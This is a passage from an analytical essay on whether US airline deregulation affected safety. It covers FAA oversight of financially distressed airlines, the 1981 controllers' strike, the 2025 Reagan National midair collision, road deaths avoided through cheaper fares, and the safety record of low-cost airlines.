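Two parts of the Department of Transportation are supposed to notice when an airline is running out of money. Its Air Carrier Fitness Division decides whether a new airline can sell tickets. An applicant must have enough money to start up and to cover three months of its first year's operating costs. The division watches a new airline closely for five years, then reviews it informally every three or four years. The division has no inspectors, so it relies on the FAA to report what is happening at airlines.

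The FAA instructs its inspectors to look for signs that an airline is under strain. Their handbook distinguishes between events that put pressure on an airline (such as a new competitor on an important route), early signs of trouble (such as high staff turnover), and late signs (such as unpaid bills). An inspector who sees these signs can visit more often.

Before 2006 the handbook did not say how serious an airline's problems had to be before an inspector acted. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005) examined five network airlines, the large ones that fly through hubs, and five growing low-cost airlines. The network airlines had lost $37.2 billion in four years. Between 2001 and 2003 the five in the study cut 12,873 mechanics and 9,920 pilots and closed 42 maintenance facilities. All five were making similar cuts, but with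 no set threshold for acting, inspectors increased surveillance only at the three in or near bankruptcy.

Inspectors also failed to finish their planned work at all five in fiscal 2003:

| Airline | Inspections planned | Not done | Share not done | Missed inspections in areas of known risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 617 | 259 | 42% | 151 |
| Delta | 582 | 234 | 40% | 49 |
| American | 614 | 168 | 27% | 78 |
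| Northwest | 834 | 147 | 18% | 108 |
| US Airways | 894 | 130 | 15% | 130 |

United and US Airways both spent part of that year in bankruptcy, yet inspectors skipped the largest share of their planned inspections at one and the smallest at the other. The plans varied widely in size, so a low completion rate may partly reflect an ambitious plan. More than half of the missed inspections were in areas where inspectors had already identified a risk. Inspectors at five of the ten airlines told auditors they were reluctant to record risks because each one would generate more inspections than they could complete.

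The low-cost airlines, by contrast, were growing rapidly. One of them increased its flights by 59 percent between 2000 and 2003 and nearly tripled its destinations while cutting its mechanics by 14 percent. FAA inspectors did not treat this as a risk, although rapid growth had contributed to the problems at Air Florida and ValuJet. The inspectors' financial data were also out of date. One airline had been in bankruptcy for seven months, and the FAA's database did not show it for six of them.

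The auditors noted that no large passenger airline had had a fatal crash in more than three years, but they pointed to less serious events. At one airline, inspectors thought that stress and fatigue among pilots flying extra hours to make up for pay cuts might have contributed to a series of incidents.

A few months later, in December 2005, a seaplane belonging to Chalk's Ocean Airways lost its right wing just after takeoff from Miami, and all 20 people aboard died. Chalk's, a small airline under Part 121, had failed to find and properly repair fatigue cracks in the wing. The NTSB also blamed the FAA for not correcting the faults in the airline's maintenance programme. According to Groff, the Fitness Division had learned before the crash that Chalk's had cancelled flights several times for maintenance and put passengers on another company's aircraft, which was against the rules. An analyst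 there asked the FAA inspector about the airline's safety record. After the inspector replied, the analyst postponed a decision, partly because someone might soon buy Chalk's. The FAA did not change its inspections.

In March 2006 the FAA gave its inspectors a guide for scoring airlines. On one of its scales, an airline that is postponing optional spending, selling assets and losing valuable suppliers scores 1 or 2 out of 10. An airline with only one of those problems scores 6 or 7, and a financially stable one scores 10. Inspectors add up the scores for finances, safety and staff, and a low total requires them to begin a formal risk review. This removes some of the vagueness that auditors had criticised, but inspectors still have to notice the problems. The inspector general later found that inspectors had missed the signs of distress at Republic Airways, a regional airline that went bankrupt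 in 2016.

The FAA had reasons for not relying on financial data. It once tried to keep a list of distressed airlines but gave up because it could not defend its ratings. Groff largely agrees that such measures are of limited use, since a credit rating falls only after an airline is in trouble, and many airlines always have poor ratings. The effect of profits on safety that Rose found is also so small that an inspector can infer very little about an airline's safety from its losses alone. Inspectors can learn more from a falling number of mechanics at an airline that is adding flights, or from repeated cancellations for repairs.

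### Should deregulation pay for its inspectors?

Section 107 of the 1978 Act required the government to report each year how many enforcement staff the FAA needed, but it did not guarantee the money to hire them. The argument for guaranteeing it is that Congress had removed the limit on the number of airlines while keeping control of the FAA's budget. When many applications came in, the FAA could process them only by taking inspectors away from airlines that were already flying. Making applicants wait would have protected existing airlines from competition, and Congress wanted to end that protection.

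The accident record is the best argument that extra inspectors are not essential, but only a very large rise in fatal accidents would have been noticeable in the six years when inspection was thinnest. A government that waited for such a rise before hiring inspectors would be acting after many people had died.

More money alone would not have been enough, because the FAA also failed to act on problems it knew about. Inspectors recorded 93 violations at ValuJet before the crash, and the FAA had repeated warnings about Chalk's. A more recent audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General found a similar failure at SkyWest, one of the largest regional airlines. For more than four years, the FAA failed to resolve problems with how SkyWest remotely cleared aircraft to fly after maintenance. Managers told inspectors to handle violations using a method that was not in the FAA's own guidance, and high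 staff turnover and slow access to SkyWest's data caused further delay.

Congress could also have charged fees so that funding for inspection grew with the market. Foreign repair stations, unlike American ones, already pay the FAA for certification and renewal, so each new foreign station brings in some of the money needed to inspect it. New airlines could pay similar fees. But fees high enough to cover years of surveillance would discourage small entrants, and an FAA that depended on airlines for its income might become as friendly with them as Schiavo feared.

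## Did crowded hubs and the 1981 controllers' strike make flying more dangerous?

Researchers have found no rise in airline accident risk after airlines built up their hubs, or after the government fired most of its air traffic controllers in 1981. The FAA limited traffic to what the remaining controllers could handle, so the main effect on passengers was delays. In January 2025, however, an airliner and a helicopter collided near an airport in the Washington area, killing 67 people. Controllers there had avoided delays by letting helicopter pilots judge their own distance from airliners.

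### Why flights bunch at hubs

Passengers changing planes don't want to wait hours for their next flight, so an airline schedules its arrivals at a hub close together and its departures soon afterwards. Each flight the airline adds to the group gives it more connections to sell.

Suppose an airport can land one aircraft every two minutes, and airlines schedule 30 arrivals evenly over half an hour. Only 15 can land in that time, and the last aircraft lands half an hour late. If the airlines spread the same flights over two hours, nobody would wait, but the runway would be idle half the time. An airline that adds a flight at a busy time also delays its rivals' passengers, without paying for that delay. Savage notes that economists wanted airports to charge more at busy times, but in the 1990s landing fees still depended on an aircraft's weight.

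Scheduled departures rose by 44 percent between 1978 and 1987. No major new airport opened between Dallas–Fort Worth in 1973 and Denver in 1995. In the ten years after 1987, departures grew by only 12 percent, and complaints about congestion faded.

The number of possible collisions grows faster than traffic. If n aircraft share the same airspace, the number of pairs that could collide is n(n − 1)/2. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs and 14 make 91, so 40 percent more traffic can double the conflicts controllers have to prevent. Most pairs never come close because controllers put aircraft in sequence, but the difficulty of their work still grows faster than the number of flights.

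### The strike

On August 3, 1981, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) went on strike. According to *The Pressures of PATCO* (Pels 1995), the union wanted a $10,000 raise for every controller, a 32-hour week instead of 40, and better pensions. The press focused on the raise, though some commentators thought the dispute was about more than money. Federal employees cannot legally strike, and President Ronald Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return before firing those who stayed out.

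The NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System* reports that about 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out. Pels gives almost 13,000, which probably includes strikers who returned to work before the deadline. The government had planned to replace strikers with supervisors and military controllers, according to the aviation blog Jetwhine (2026). These replacements could not handle the usual traffic, so the FAA limited flights at the busiest airports. The NTSB found that the system could handle only 75 to 83 percent of the airline flights scheduled before the strike.

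The FAA took years to rebuild the workforce. In March 1986, GAO found that the FAA still had fewer controllers than before the strike and far fewer fully qualified ones. Only 66 percent of controllers were fully qualified, below the FAA's target of 75 percent. In 1987, the total number of controllers was still below its pre-strike level, although airlines were making far more flights than in 1981.

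### Did the risk rise?

The NTSB surveyed 45 air traffic facilities in August and September 1981 and interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors. In an October letter, the NTSB (1981) warned the FAA about fatigue and stress among controllers who were working longer hours with heavier workloads. After a follow-up study in 1983, the NTSB was still concerned about fatigue, and also about how the FAA reported and investigated controllers' and pilots' errors.

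Those concerns about reporting matter because the early evidence was mostly counts of controller errors. For August 1981, PATCO counted 58 errors and the Air Line Pilots Association counted 30. *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace System* compares weekly error counts from January 1980 to July 1982 and finds fewer errors per flight after the strike than before.

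The lower error rate doesn't show that the replacements were as good as the strikers. Cutting flights by a fifth reduces the number of pairs of aircraft that could come too close by about a third. If errors depend on the number of pairs, errors per flight would fall by about a fifth even if the controllers were no better. The result does suggest that cutting traffic protected passengers, which was the purpose of the cuts.

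GAO was more worried. It wrote in a heading of its 1986 report that the level of air traffic control safety "has Diminished Since the Strike". GAO studied FAA data on staffing, overtime and traffic, but its conclusion probably rests largely on the opinions of the controllers, supervisors and managers it surveyed. They would notice tired colleagues and inexperienced trainees before any accident happened, but many were also unhappy with their managers.

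Accident records are more reassuring. In her study of airline profits and accidents, Rose found no jump in the industry's risk after 1978 or 1981. She also cites Oster and Zorn's finding that air traffic control was the primary factor in less than 5 percent of major jet airline accidents between 1970 and 1986.

Because that share is so small, a doubling of accidents due mainly to air traffic control would have raised the total by less than 5 percent. At the accident rates of the mid-1990s, that is about ten more accidents in a decade, which is within the range of chance. Rose's result therefore rules out a large rise in airlines' overall risk, but not a doubling of the risk from controllers' mistakes.

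### Counting near-collisions

Reports of near midair collisions rose in the mid-1980s, and by 1987 they were among the most discussed problems in aviation. But Rose points out that the FAA had begun using software that automatically reported aircraft flying closer together than the rules allowed. She thinks this raised the number of reports whether or not more aircraft were coming too close to each other.

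Some of the increase may still have been real, since there were more flights and fewer experienced controllers. Nobody can tell how much from the reports alone, because traffic and the counting method changed in the same years.

### Trading danger for delay

Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. When they have too much traffic, they can slow aircraft down, make them circle, or hold them on the ground before departure. The FAA did this across the country after the strike. When equipment fails, controllers can similarly leave more space between aircraft until it is working again. According to Aviation Week's *NTSB Report Declares ATC System 'Safe'*, the NTSB investigated computer, power and radio failures in air traffic control in the 1990s and concluded that they made the system less efficient but that it was "very safe".

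Slowing traffic can keep collisions from increasing even when there are too few controllers for the number of flights. This is probably the main reason congestion did not show up in the accident figures.

### What collision-warning equipment added

In 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress then required large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which does not depend on controllers. Savage lists TCAS among the few real improvements of the period. The FAA also required small aircraft in some areas to carry transponders, radio devices that report the aircraft's altitude to controllers and other aircraft.

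TCAS sends signals to nearby transponders and uses the replies to estimate how soon the two aircraft could meet. In simplified form:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

At a closing speed of 200 knots, an aircraft one nautical mile away is 18 seconds from a collision. TCAS first gives a "traffic advisory", which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend, which airline pilots are trained to follow even if a controller has given a different instruction.

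TCAS probably made controllers' errors less deadly, but its effect is hard to measure because collisions were already rare. Oster and Zorn's figure is from before TCAS was required, so it covers a system without this backup.

### The collision near Reagan National

On January 29, 2025, the controller asked the pilots of the PSA Airlines jet approaching Reagan National to switch from runway 1 to runway 33. The new path crossed Route 4, a helicopter route along the Potomac River. An Army instructor in the helicopter twice told the controller that he could see the jet and would stay clear of it. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong aircraft from a line of distant lights, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* by Homendy (2026), who chairs the board.

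Controllers switched the runway because of crowding. Potomac TRACON, the regional facility that directs aircraft toward the airport, had agreed with the tower to leave four miles between arrivals, which is enough time for a departure. After the crash, the FAA found that the gap was shorter than four miles about 40 percent of the time. To make room, controllers sent some arrivals to runway 33. Only 5 to 7 percent of arrivals from the south landed there, and the helicopter crew was probably not expecting one.

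Airlines' schedules made the crowding worse. Reagan National is one of the few American airports where the government still limits the number of flights, but airlines could choose when to fly within each two-hour period and often packed their flights into the middle hour. New York's LaGuardia Airport has a limit for each half hour, and the NTSB recommended half-hour limits for Reagan National too.

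The FAA could also have slowed the traffic. In 2023 Potomac TRACON asked for a lower arrival rate at the airport, but its manager told investigators that the request went no further because it was "too political". For at least ten years, Potomac TRACON also had a system for spacing arrivals by time but did not use it. As of February 2025, the FAA had put that project on hold for lack of money.

The helicopter route left almost no room for error. A helicopter at the maximum altitude of 200 feet over the river's east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner landing on runway 33, and the allowable errors in the helicopter's altimeter could add up to more than 100 feet. On the northern part of the route, 260 of the 523 flights the NTSB examined went above the limit. AVweb reports that the board's finding of probable cause centred on where the FAA put the route and on the failure of several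 organisations to deal with known risks.

Controllers relied on "visual separation" to fit helicopters and airliners together. Radar rules required the aircraft to be 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, but if a helicopter pilot reported seeing the airliner, the controller could drop those minimums and leave the pilot to avoid it. Applying the radar rules every time would have meant holding helicopters and sending some airliners around for another approach. Controllers at Reagan National were accepting more risk to avoid delay, which the tower's operations manager described as a habit of "just make it work". In 1981 the FAA had done the opposite, accepting delay to avoid more risk.

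The NTSB rejected a shortage of controllers as the explanation because the tower, though below its staffing target, had enough people on duty that night to put separate controllers in charge of airliners and helicopters. The supervisor left one controller doing both jobs, with up to 12 aircraft to handle. Splitting the work would have given one controller seven airplanes and the other five helicopters. Experienced controllers had left after the FAA lowered the tower's pay grade in 2018, but the NTSB could not connect this with the accident.

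### Warnings that nobody added up

The airport had plenty of near-collisions before the crash, and the number depended on who or what was counting:

| Near Reagan National | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | about 1.5 |
| TCAS instructions to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles | April 2023 to March 2025 | about 15 |
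| Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |

In many of the encounters in the last row, the pilots could see each other and were in no danger. Even so, airplanes and helicopters on the two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of each other 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025. FAA software produced 874 reports of possible conflicts in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers did not classify any of them as a near midair collision. After a near-collision at the same place in 2013, controllers proposed moving Route 4, but the FAA did not move it.

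TCAS could do little that close to the ground. The jet's pilots got a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, when the helicopter was just over one nautical mile away, but they were busy lining up with the runway and had learned not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and TCAS does not give a resolution advisory to a descending aircraft below 900 feet because its designers wanted to avoid constant false alarms near airports.

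In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system that could give these instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90 percent. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast could have given the jet's pilots their first alert 59 seconds before impact.

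One collision does not overturn accident statistics based on millions of flights, but it shows why they are a poor guide to how much safety margin is left. Accident rates do not include close calls, such as those over the Potomac before the collision.

### The 2025 shutdown

Nine months later the FAA again chose to slow air traffic. The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because Congress had not passed a budget. Controllers had to work without pay, and more of them stayed away as the shutdown continued. The FAA ordered airlines to cut their domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4 percent starting November 7, and planned to raise the cut to 10 percent within a week. It stopped at 6 percent as staffing improved, and lifted the order on November 17.

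The order resembled the limits of 1981, but the cuts were much smaller and lasted only ten days. Thousands of passengers had their flights cancelled. There is no way to know whether the cuts prevented an accident, because such a short period would very probably have passed without a collision anyway.

### Deregulation or public funding?

Deregulation explains some of the crowding, because it let airlines build hubs and bunch their flights, but it explains much less of the growth in traffic. Savage and his co-author estimated that it raised departures by only 6.7 percent. If so, departures would still have grown by about 35 percent between 1978 and 1987 without it.

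Savage did not estimate deaths from congestion, but a rough limit is possible. At his mid-1990s death rate, large airlines making 7 million departures a year would have had about 124 deaths a year. If air traffic control was the main factor in 5 percent of those deaths, that is about six a year. Even if bunched schedules had doubled this part of the risk, they would account for about three of the six. Collisions tend to kill more people than other accidents, so the true figure could be higher.

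The strike had little to do with deregulation. The controllers worked for the federal government and struck over pay, hours and pensions. Reagan could have fired them even if the CAB had still been setting fares. The FAA was responsible for the slow recovery, since it hired and trained the replacements.

The government also decided how much to spend on equipment. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed using much of the ticket-tax fund to pay for the daily running of air traffic control, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Airport and Airway Congestion*. That year the FAA announced a major plan to modernise the system, which it cancelled in 1994 when the work was years late and far over budget. According to Savage, many people blamed Congress for interfering with how the FAA spent the fund, and government purchasing rules for delaying new equipment.

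One proposed remedy was to take air traffic control out of the Department of Transportation's budget and fund it entirely through user fees. Controllers would then probably have been paid during the 2025 shutdown, and more traffic would automatically have brought more money for staff and equipment. But money was only part of the problem at Reagan National. The FAA could have moved the helicopter route at little cost, and its controllers had asked it to.

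## How many lives did cheaper fares save by taking people off the road?

Cheaper fares probably saved between 100 and 300 lives a year in the 1980s because some people flew instead of driving. The best-known estimate is 200 to 300, but it is based on 24 years of national data, and the true figure could be close to zero or twice that estimate.

### One trip by car and by air

In the late 1980s, 12.8 people died per billion passenger miles of driving, compared with 0.27 on large airlines. When fares drop, some people fly instead of driving. According to Savage, a traveller may take a commuter flight to the nearest hub instead of driving there, or a family may fly to a distant holiday instead of driving to a different one.

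On a 500-mile trip, these rates give 6.4 deaths per million travellers by car and 0.14 by air. Moving a million such trips from road to air would therefore save about six lives. McKenzie and Shughart estimated a much higher saving, more than 35 lives per billion miles. Their car figure of 35.7 deaths per billion miles is close to the 1980 rate for all road deaths per vehicle mile. That rate includes pedestrians and truck drivers, and it does not adjust for cars that carry several people.

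Evans, Frick and Schwing (1990), in *Is It Safer to Fly or Drive?*, warned against this kind of comparison. They also noted that the driving that competes with flying is mostly on rural interstates, and that risk varies enormously among drivers. Ladkin (1997), in *To Drive or To Fly*, reports their corrections, in which drivers on rural interstates had about half the average death rate and drivers with the age and sex of typical airline passengers had a rate about 24 percent below average.

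| 500-mile trip, 1980s death rates | Deaths per million travellers |
|---|---|
| Average car trip | 6.4 |
| Driver with the age and sex of airline passengers | 4.9 |
| The same driver on rural interstates | 2.4 |
| Sober, belted 40-year-old in a heavy car on rural interstates | 0.4 |
| Large airline, counted by miles | 0.14 |
| Large airline, nonstop, counted by boardings | 0.26 |
| Large airline with one change of plane, counted by boardings | 0.52 |

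The boarding figures use Savage's rate for 1992–96 and are the fairer measure for a trip this short.

Flying 500 miles instead of driving is little or no safer for a careful middle-aged driver. Evans and colleagues calculated that a drunk, unbelted 18-year-old man in a light car on average roads had over 1,000 times the careful driver's risk of dying. The number of lives saved therefore depends heavily on which drivers switched to flying.

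Evans and colleagues concluded that the careful driver was slightly safer driving than flying on trips of up to 600 miles. Sivak, Weintraub and Flannagan (1991), in *Nonstop Flying Is Safer Than Driving*, replied that the risk of flying depends on the number of flights, not the distance. The average trip in the data included 1.6 flights, so Evans and colleagues had overstated the risk of a nonstop trip. With that correction, flying was safer beyond 303 miles for the careful driver and beyond 37 miles for the average one. Arnold Barnett, who had measured the death risk on jets, objected that Evans and colleagues had included propeller aircraft. He put the careful driver's break-even distance for jets at about 130 miles, which is too short for flying to save much time.

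### Bylow and Savage's four steps

Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, used one observation a year for 1965 to 1988. They first estimated how much people drove on interstates and main rural roads, leaving out city streets, where nobody chooses between a car and a plane. The relevant part of their equation is:

ln(car miles) = −0.092 × ln(departures) + 0.176 × ln(air fare ÷ gasoline price) + other factors

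The other factors were the number of licensed drivers, the length of the interstate system, average highway speed and national income per person. In the model, people drive 0.176 percent fewer miles if flying becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to gasoline, and 0.092 percent fewer if airlines add 1 percent more flights.

Savage's figures for the effect of deregulation are 8.6 percent lower fares and 6.7 percent more departures. They come from equations that allowed for wages, fuel prices, aircraft size, trip length and a steady trend, and included a term for the years from 1978 onward.

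Bylow and Savage then put these changes into the driving equation. The lower fares account for a drop in car miles of about 1.5 percent (8.6 × 0.176), and the extra flights for about 0.6 percent (6.7 × 0.092). They report a total drop of 2.2 percent, or 104 billion miles over 11 years.

Finally, they multiplied the miles not driven each year by that year's death rate. In 1988, Americans drove about 11 billion fewer intercity miles, and the national rate was 2.46 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which gives 270 deaths avoided. The average was 275 a year. Using the death rate for rural roads, which was about 50 percent higher, raised the average to 400. They then reduced both averages by 24.1 percent, to 205 and 307, because airline passengers are safer drivers than average.

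### Estimates from 27 to 1,700

McKenzie and Warner (1987), in *The Impact of Airline Deregulation on Highway Safety*, found a much larger effect. They estimated that deregulation had cut passenger-car travel by 3.9 percent a year, preventing more than 600,000 accidents and just under 1,700 deaths a year. Another version of their model, in which the effect grew each year, gave an even larger reduction.

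Most of the gap comes from what each pair of researchers measured. McKenzie and Warner estimated a 3.9 percent reduction in all car travel, including commuting and shopping, which came to about 53 billion miles in 1987. Bylow and Savage estimated a 2.2 percent reduction in intercity car travel, or 10.7 billion miles. McKenzie and Warner also had no variable for air fares. They predicted car travel from 1966 to 1985 using population, income, highway speed and the cost of driving, and attributed any remaining change after deregulation to deregulation itself. If people drove less after 1978 for a reason the model omitted, that drop would be counted as an effect of deregulation.

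McKenzie's own figures for air travel make the larger estimate hard to believe. McKenzie calculated that deregulation added 671 billion passenger miles of flying between 1978 and 1988, or 61 billion a year. If each car had carried only one person, the 53 billion missing car miles would mean that almost nine-tenths of the extra flying replaced driving. With two people in each car, the lost car travel would exceed the extra flying. By the same test, Bylow and Savage's estimate implies that between 15 and 31 percent of the extra flying replaced driving, which is at least possible.

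McKenzie also reported a much lower estimate of about 27 road deaths avoided a year. The FAA had asked airline industry experts what would happen if fares fell, and they thought only 5 percent of the extra family travel would come from people who would have driven. McKenzie applied that share to his 671 billion miles. The result depends on the experts' guess, just as the 1,700 depends on crediting deregulation with every unexplained change in driving.

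### How much weight can 24 years of data carry?

The range of 205 to 307 reflects only the choice between two road death rates. Bylow and Savage did not report the uncertainty in their estimate that car miles fell by 2.2 percent. The effect of fares on driving is statistically clear in their data, but the effect of deregulation on fares is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effects of deregulation on flights and of flights on driving are not significant even at that level. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, the 95 percent range for the fall in car miles runs from zero to about 4.6 percent. If the extra flights had no effect on driving, the estimate drops to roughly 145 to 220 deaths prevented a year.

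Many of Bylow and Savage's variables also rose or fell together over the period, which makes it hard to separate their effects. They thought this didn't matter because they only wanted to make predictions, but they needed the separate effects to predict what would have happened if fares and flights had been different and everything else the same.

Another warning sign is the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when a model's errors in one year are unrelated to those in the next. In their driving equation it was 0.72. They judged this acceptable, but such a low value usually means that the errors persist, which makes results look more certain than they are. When they re-estimated the equation using year-to-year changes, the statistic rose to 1.43 and the estimated effect of fares barely changed, from 0.176 to 0.160. This is the best evidence in the paper that the link between fares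 and driving is real.

The answer also depends on how much of the fall in fares the Act caused. In Bylow and Savage's model, real fares would have fallen by about 3 percent a year without deregulation, so only the extra drop counts as its effect. Attributing more of the decline to the Act would raise the estimate of lives saved. Bylow and Savage also treated 1978 as fully deregulated, although Congress passed the Act that October, and so counted 294 deaths avoided that year.

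The average fare may be the wrong one to use, however, because people are most likely to drive short trips. McKenzie notes that the CAB had held down fares on short routes and let airlines recover the money on long ones, so passengers on short trips generally lost from deregulation. But Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston found that flights on routes of less than 500 miles became 11 percent more frequent, which would have attracted some drivers.

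The estimate depends even more on which roads people would have driven. For their higher figure, Bylow and Savage assumed that the missing trips would have been on rural roads with above-average death rates. Evans and colleagues assumed that long-distance drivers use rural interstates, which had about half the average rate. That assumption would cut the 205 to about 100. Some of the missing miles would probably have been on more dangerous two-lane roads, so 100 is nearer the bottom of the range than the middle. The 24.1 percent reduction may also be too large, because the travellers attracted by cheap fares were probably younger and poorer than the typical passenger of the 1980s. Bylow and Savage raised this possibility but had no data on it.

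### Driving after September 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001, provided a better test of whether people switch between planes and cars, because air travel dropped suddenly for reasons unrelated to the roads. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) compared road deaths after the attacks with the number expected from earlier trends, the weather and road conditions. They found 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and attributed as many as 2,300 in all to the attacks. Another version of the paper gives 344 a month and a total of about 2,170. The rise in road deaths varied widely between states and was larger where driving increased more.

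This supports the idea that some travellers die because they drive instead of flying, but the monthly figure looks too large for that to be the only cause. At 12.8 deaths per billion passenger miles, 327 deaths would require about 26 billion passenger miles to move to the roads each month. American airlines flew only around 40 billion domestic passenger miles in a normal month then, and most of their passengers kept flying. Many of the extra deaths must have had other causes, such as more local driving or worse driving by anxious people.

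The people who were afraid to fly also probably included many who would never have switched to driving to save $20. The airport security introduced after the attacks is closer to a fare increase, because it added time and cost to every flight and mattered most on short trips. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an estimate that these delays and costs led to 500 or more extra road deaths a year, and refers to earlier work by Blalock's team. This estimate is larger than Bylow and Savage's, although by 2001 there was much more air travel to divert.

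Sivak updated his comparison of flying and driving in American Scientist's *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks*. He and Michael Flannagan measured the risk of flying per flight and the risk of driving for drivers only, on intercity interstates. Science News' *Unfounded Fear* reported their finding that driving the length of an average nonstop flight, about 710 miles, was 65 times as risky as flying it. The article gives 1,511 driver deaths over 345 billion kilometres on those interstates in 2000, or about seven per billion miles, roughly half the rate for all driving in the late 1980s.

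More recent writers have used the same argument against costly safety rules. In an article for the Cato Institute, Weisman and Van Doren (2020) note that 36,560 Americans died on the roads in 2018, and that the two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed fewer than half as many people as died on the roads in an average week that year. They put the death rate per billion passenger miles at 7.28 by car and 0.07 by air, and warn that higher fares would push travellers onto the roads. They give no new estimate of how many people would switch to driving.

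By these figures, driving is now more than 100 times as deadly per mile as flying, compared with 47 times in the late 1980s. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *From airport security lines to the Danger Zone* gives a ratio of 1,200 for a recent ten-year period. But moving a million 500-mile trips from road to air would save between three and four lives at the newer rates, compared with about six in the 1980s. The saving depends on the difference between the two death rates, not their ratio, and that difference has shrunk because cars and roads have become safer.

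### The net total

Savage set the road deaths avoided against the extra deaths he attributed to new airlines, airlines in financial trouble and the switch to commuter aircraft:

| Change in deaths per year (Savage) | Largest saving | Smallest saving |
|---|---|---|
| New airlines | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Airlines in financial trouble | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Commuter aircraft replacing jets | +5.2 | +8 |
| Less driving | −307 | −205 |
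| Net effect | −298 | −193 |

The extra air deaths come to between 9 and 12 a year, and Savage concluded that the debate about deregulation and safety should focus on the roads.

Savage left out the risk of the extra flying. If deregulation added 61 billion passenger miles a year, as McKenzie estimated, about 16 more people a year would have died at the normal airline rate of 0.27 deaths per billion. Savage's three components could also be larger than he thought. The high ends of the plausible ranges are about ten deaths a year from new airlines, six from financial trouble and eight from commuter flying. Adding the extra flying brings the air total to about 40, still well below the 100 road deaths avoided with the interstate correction. The extra air deaths would outnumber the road deaths avoided only if the FAA's experts were right about the 5 percent.

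According to Bylow and Savage, 1,139 people died in commercial aviation accidents from 1979 to 1989, or about 104 a year. Even if continued regulation had prevented all of those deaths, it would have saved fewer people than their lower estimate of the road deaths avoided. Their conclusion therefore depends much less on the disputes over accident trends, as long as the road estimate is about right.

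### Different people, different risks

The gains and losses fell partly on the same people. A driver who switched to a cheap flight became safer and saved money or time, and other road users gained because there were fewer cars to hit them. But a small-town passenger who lost jet service and would have flown anyway took on extra risk without benefiting from safer roads on that trip. So did someone who had always flown and happened to book with an airline that was skimping on maintenance.

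The usual defence of adding air and road deaths together is that a life counts the same whether it ends in a car or an aircraft, and nobody knew in advance who would die. Congress had to choose one law for everyone, so the total is a reasonable measure of whether the 1978 Act increased deaths overall. Many of the passengers who bore extra risk also paid lower fares or had more flights to choose from. Savage also found a net benefit in money, even though he valued each air death at $4 million and each road death at only $1.5 million, which favours critics of deregulation. He estimated a cost of $36 million to $48 million a year against safety benefits of $300 million to $500 million.

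The main objection is that passengers did not agree to the risk. A driver can slow down, stay sober or stop for the night, but a passenger usually doesn't know about a badly repaired engine and can do nothing about it. This also weakens the argument that some passengers would prefer a cheaper, slightly riskier flight.

The net total also doesn't justify neglecting airline safety, because cheap fares saved the lives on the roads, not poor maintenance or thin inspection. The government could have allowed fare competition and paid for more inspectors. Extra safety spending does raise fares if airlines have to pay for it, and higher fares put some travelers back on the road. Based on Bylow and Savage's estimate, a 1 percent rise in all fares in the 1980s would have caused about 17 to 25 road deaths a year, or about half as many if those travelers drove mainly on interstates. A rule that raised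 fares that much would have to prevent at least that many air deaths to save lives overall. But many safety measures cost far less. For example, the FAA expected the 1995 commuter rule to add well under a dollar to the average ticket on small aircraft.

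## Are low-cost airlines in other countries less safe?

In North America and Europe, low-cost airlines have about the same safety record as the full-service airlines they compete with. In Indonesia, where many new airlines started up under a weak safety regulator, low-cost airlines had several fatal crashes, but so did the state-owned national airline. Passengers' risk varies far more between groups of countries than between low-cost and full-service airlines.

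### Counting airlines or counting flights

The simplest comparisons count the airlines that have had no fatal crashes, which favors airlines that fly less. The New Daily (2015), an Australian news site, reported that about 92 percent of budget airlines and 85 percent of full-service ones had gone ten years without a fatal crash. If every airline averaged one fatal crash per two million flights, an airline making 20,000 flights a year would have a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and an airline making 200,000 would have a 37 percent chance. Budget airlines tend to be younger and smaller, so they would look safer on this measure even if they were no safer.

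Accidents per departure are a fairer measure, and two American studies allow this comparison. Flouris and Reyes compared the four largest low-cost airlines with the five largest mainline and four largest regional airlines for 2000–04, leaving out the September 2001 attacks. Pérez-Granja and colleagues mainly studied profits, but they give average accidents and departures for both kinds of airline, and the rates below are calculated from those averages.

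| Accidents per million departures | Low-cost | Full-service |
|---|---|---|
| Flouris and Reyes, US, 2000–04 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Pérez-Granja and colleagues, US, 1991–2018 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

FlightGlobal's *Study highlights superior strategy and organisation* reports that Flouris and Reyes credited the low-cost airlines' "strategic choices and organisational cultures". But Southwest made most of the flights in their low-cost group, so the result may be weak evidence about the other three. Large mainline airlines also fly more long routes, where there is more time for turbulence to seriously injure someone, and such an injury counts as an accident.

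The second study covers more airlines and years and shows no real difference in accidents. Low-cost airlines reported fewer incidents, about 14 per million departures against 21 for other airlines, but they may have reported a smaller share of their incidents. The average flight was almost the same length in both groups, at 993 miles for low-cost airlines and 1,023 for the others, so short flights do not distort this comparison.

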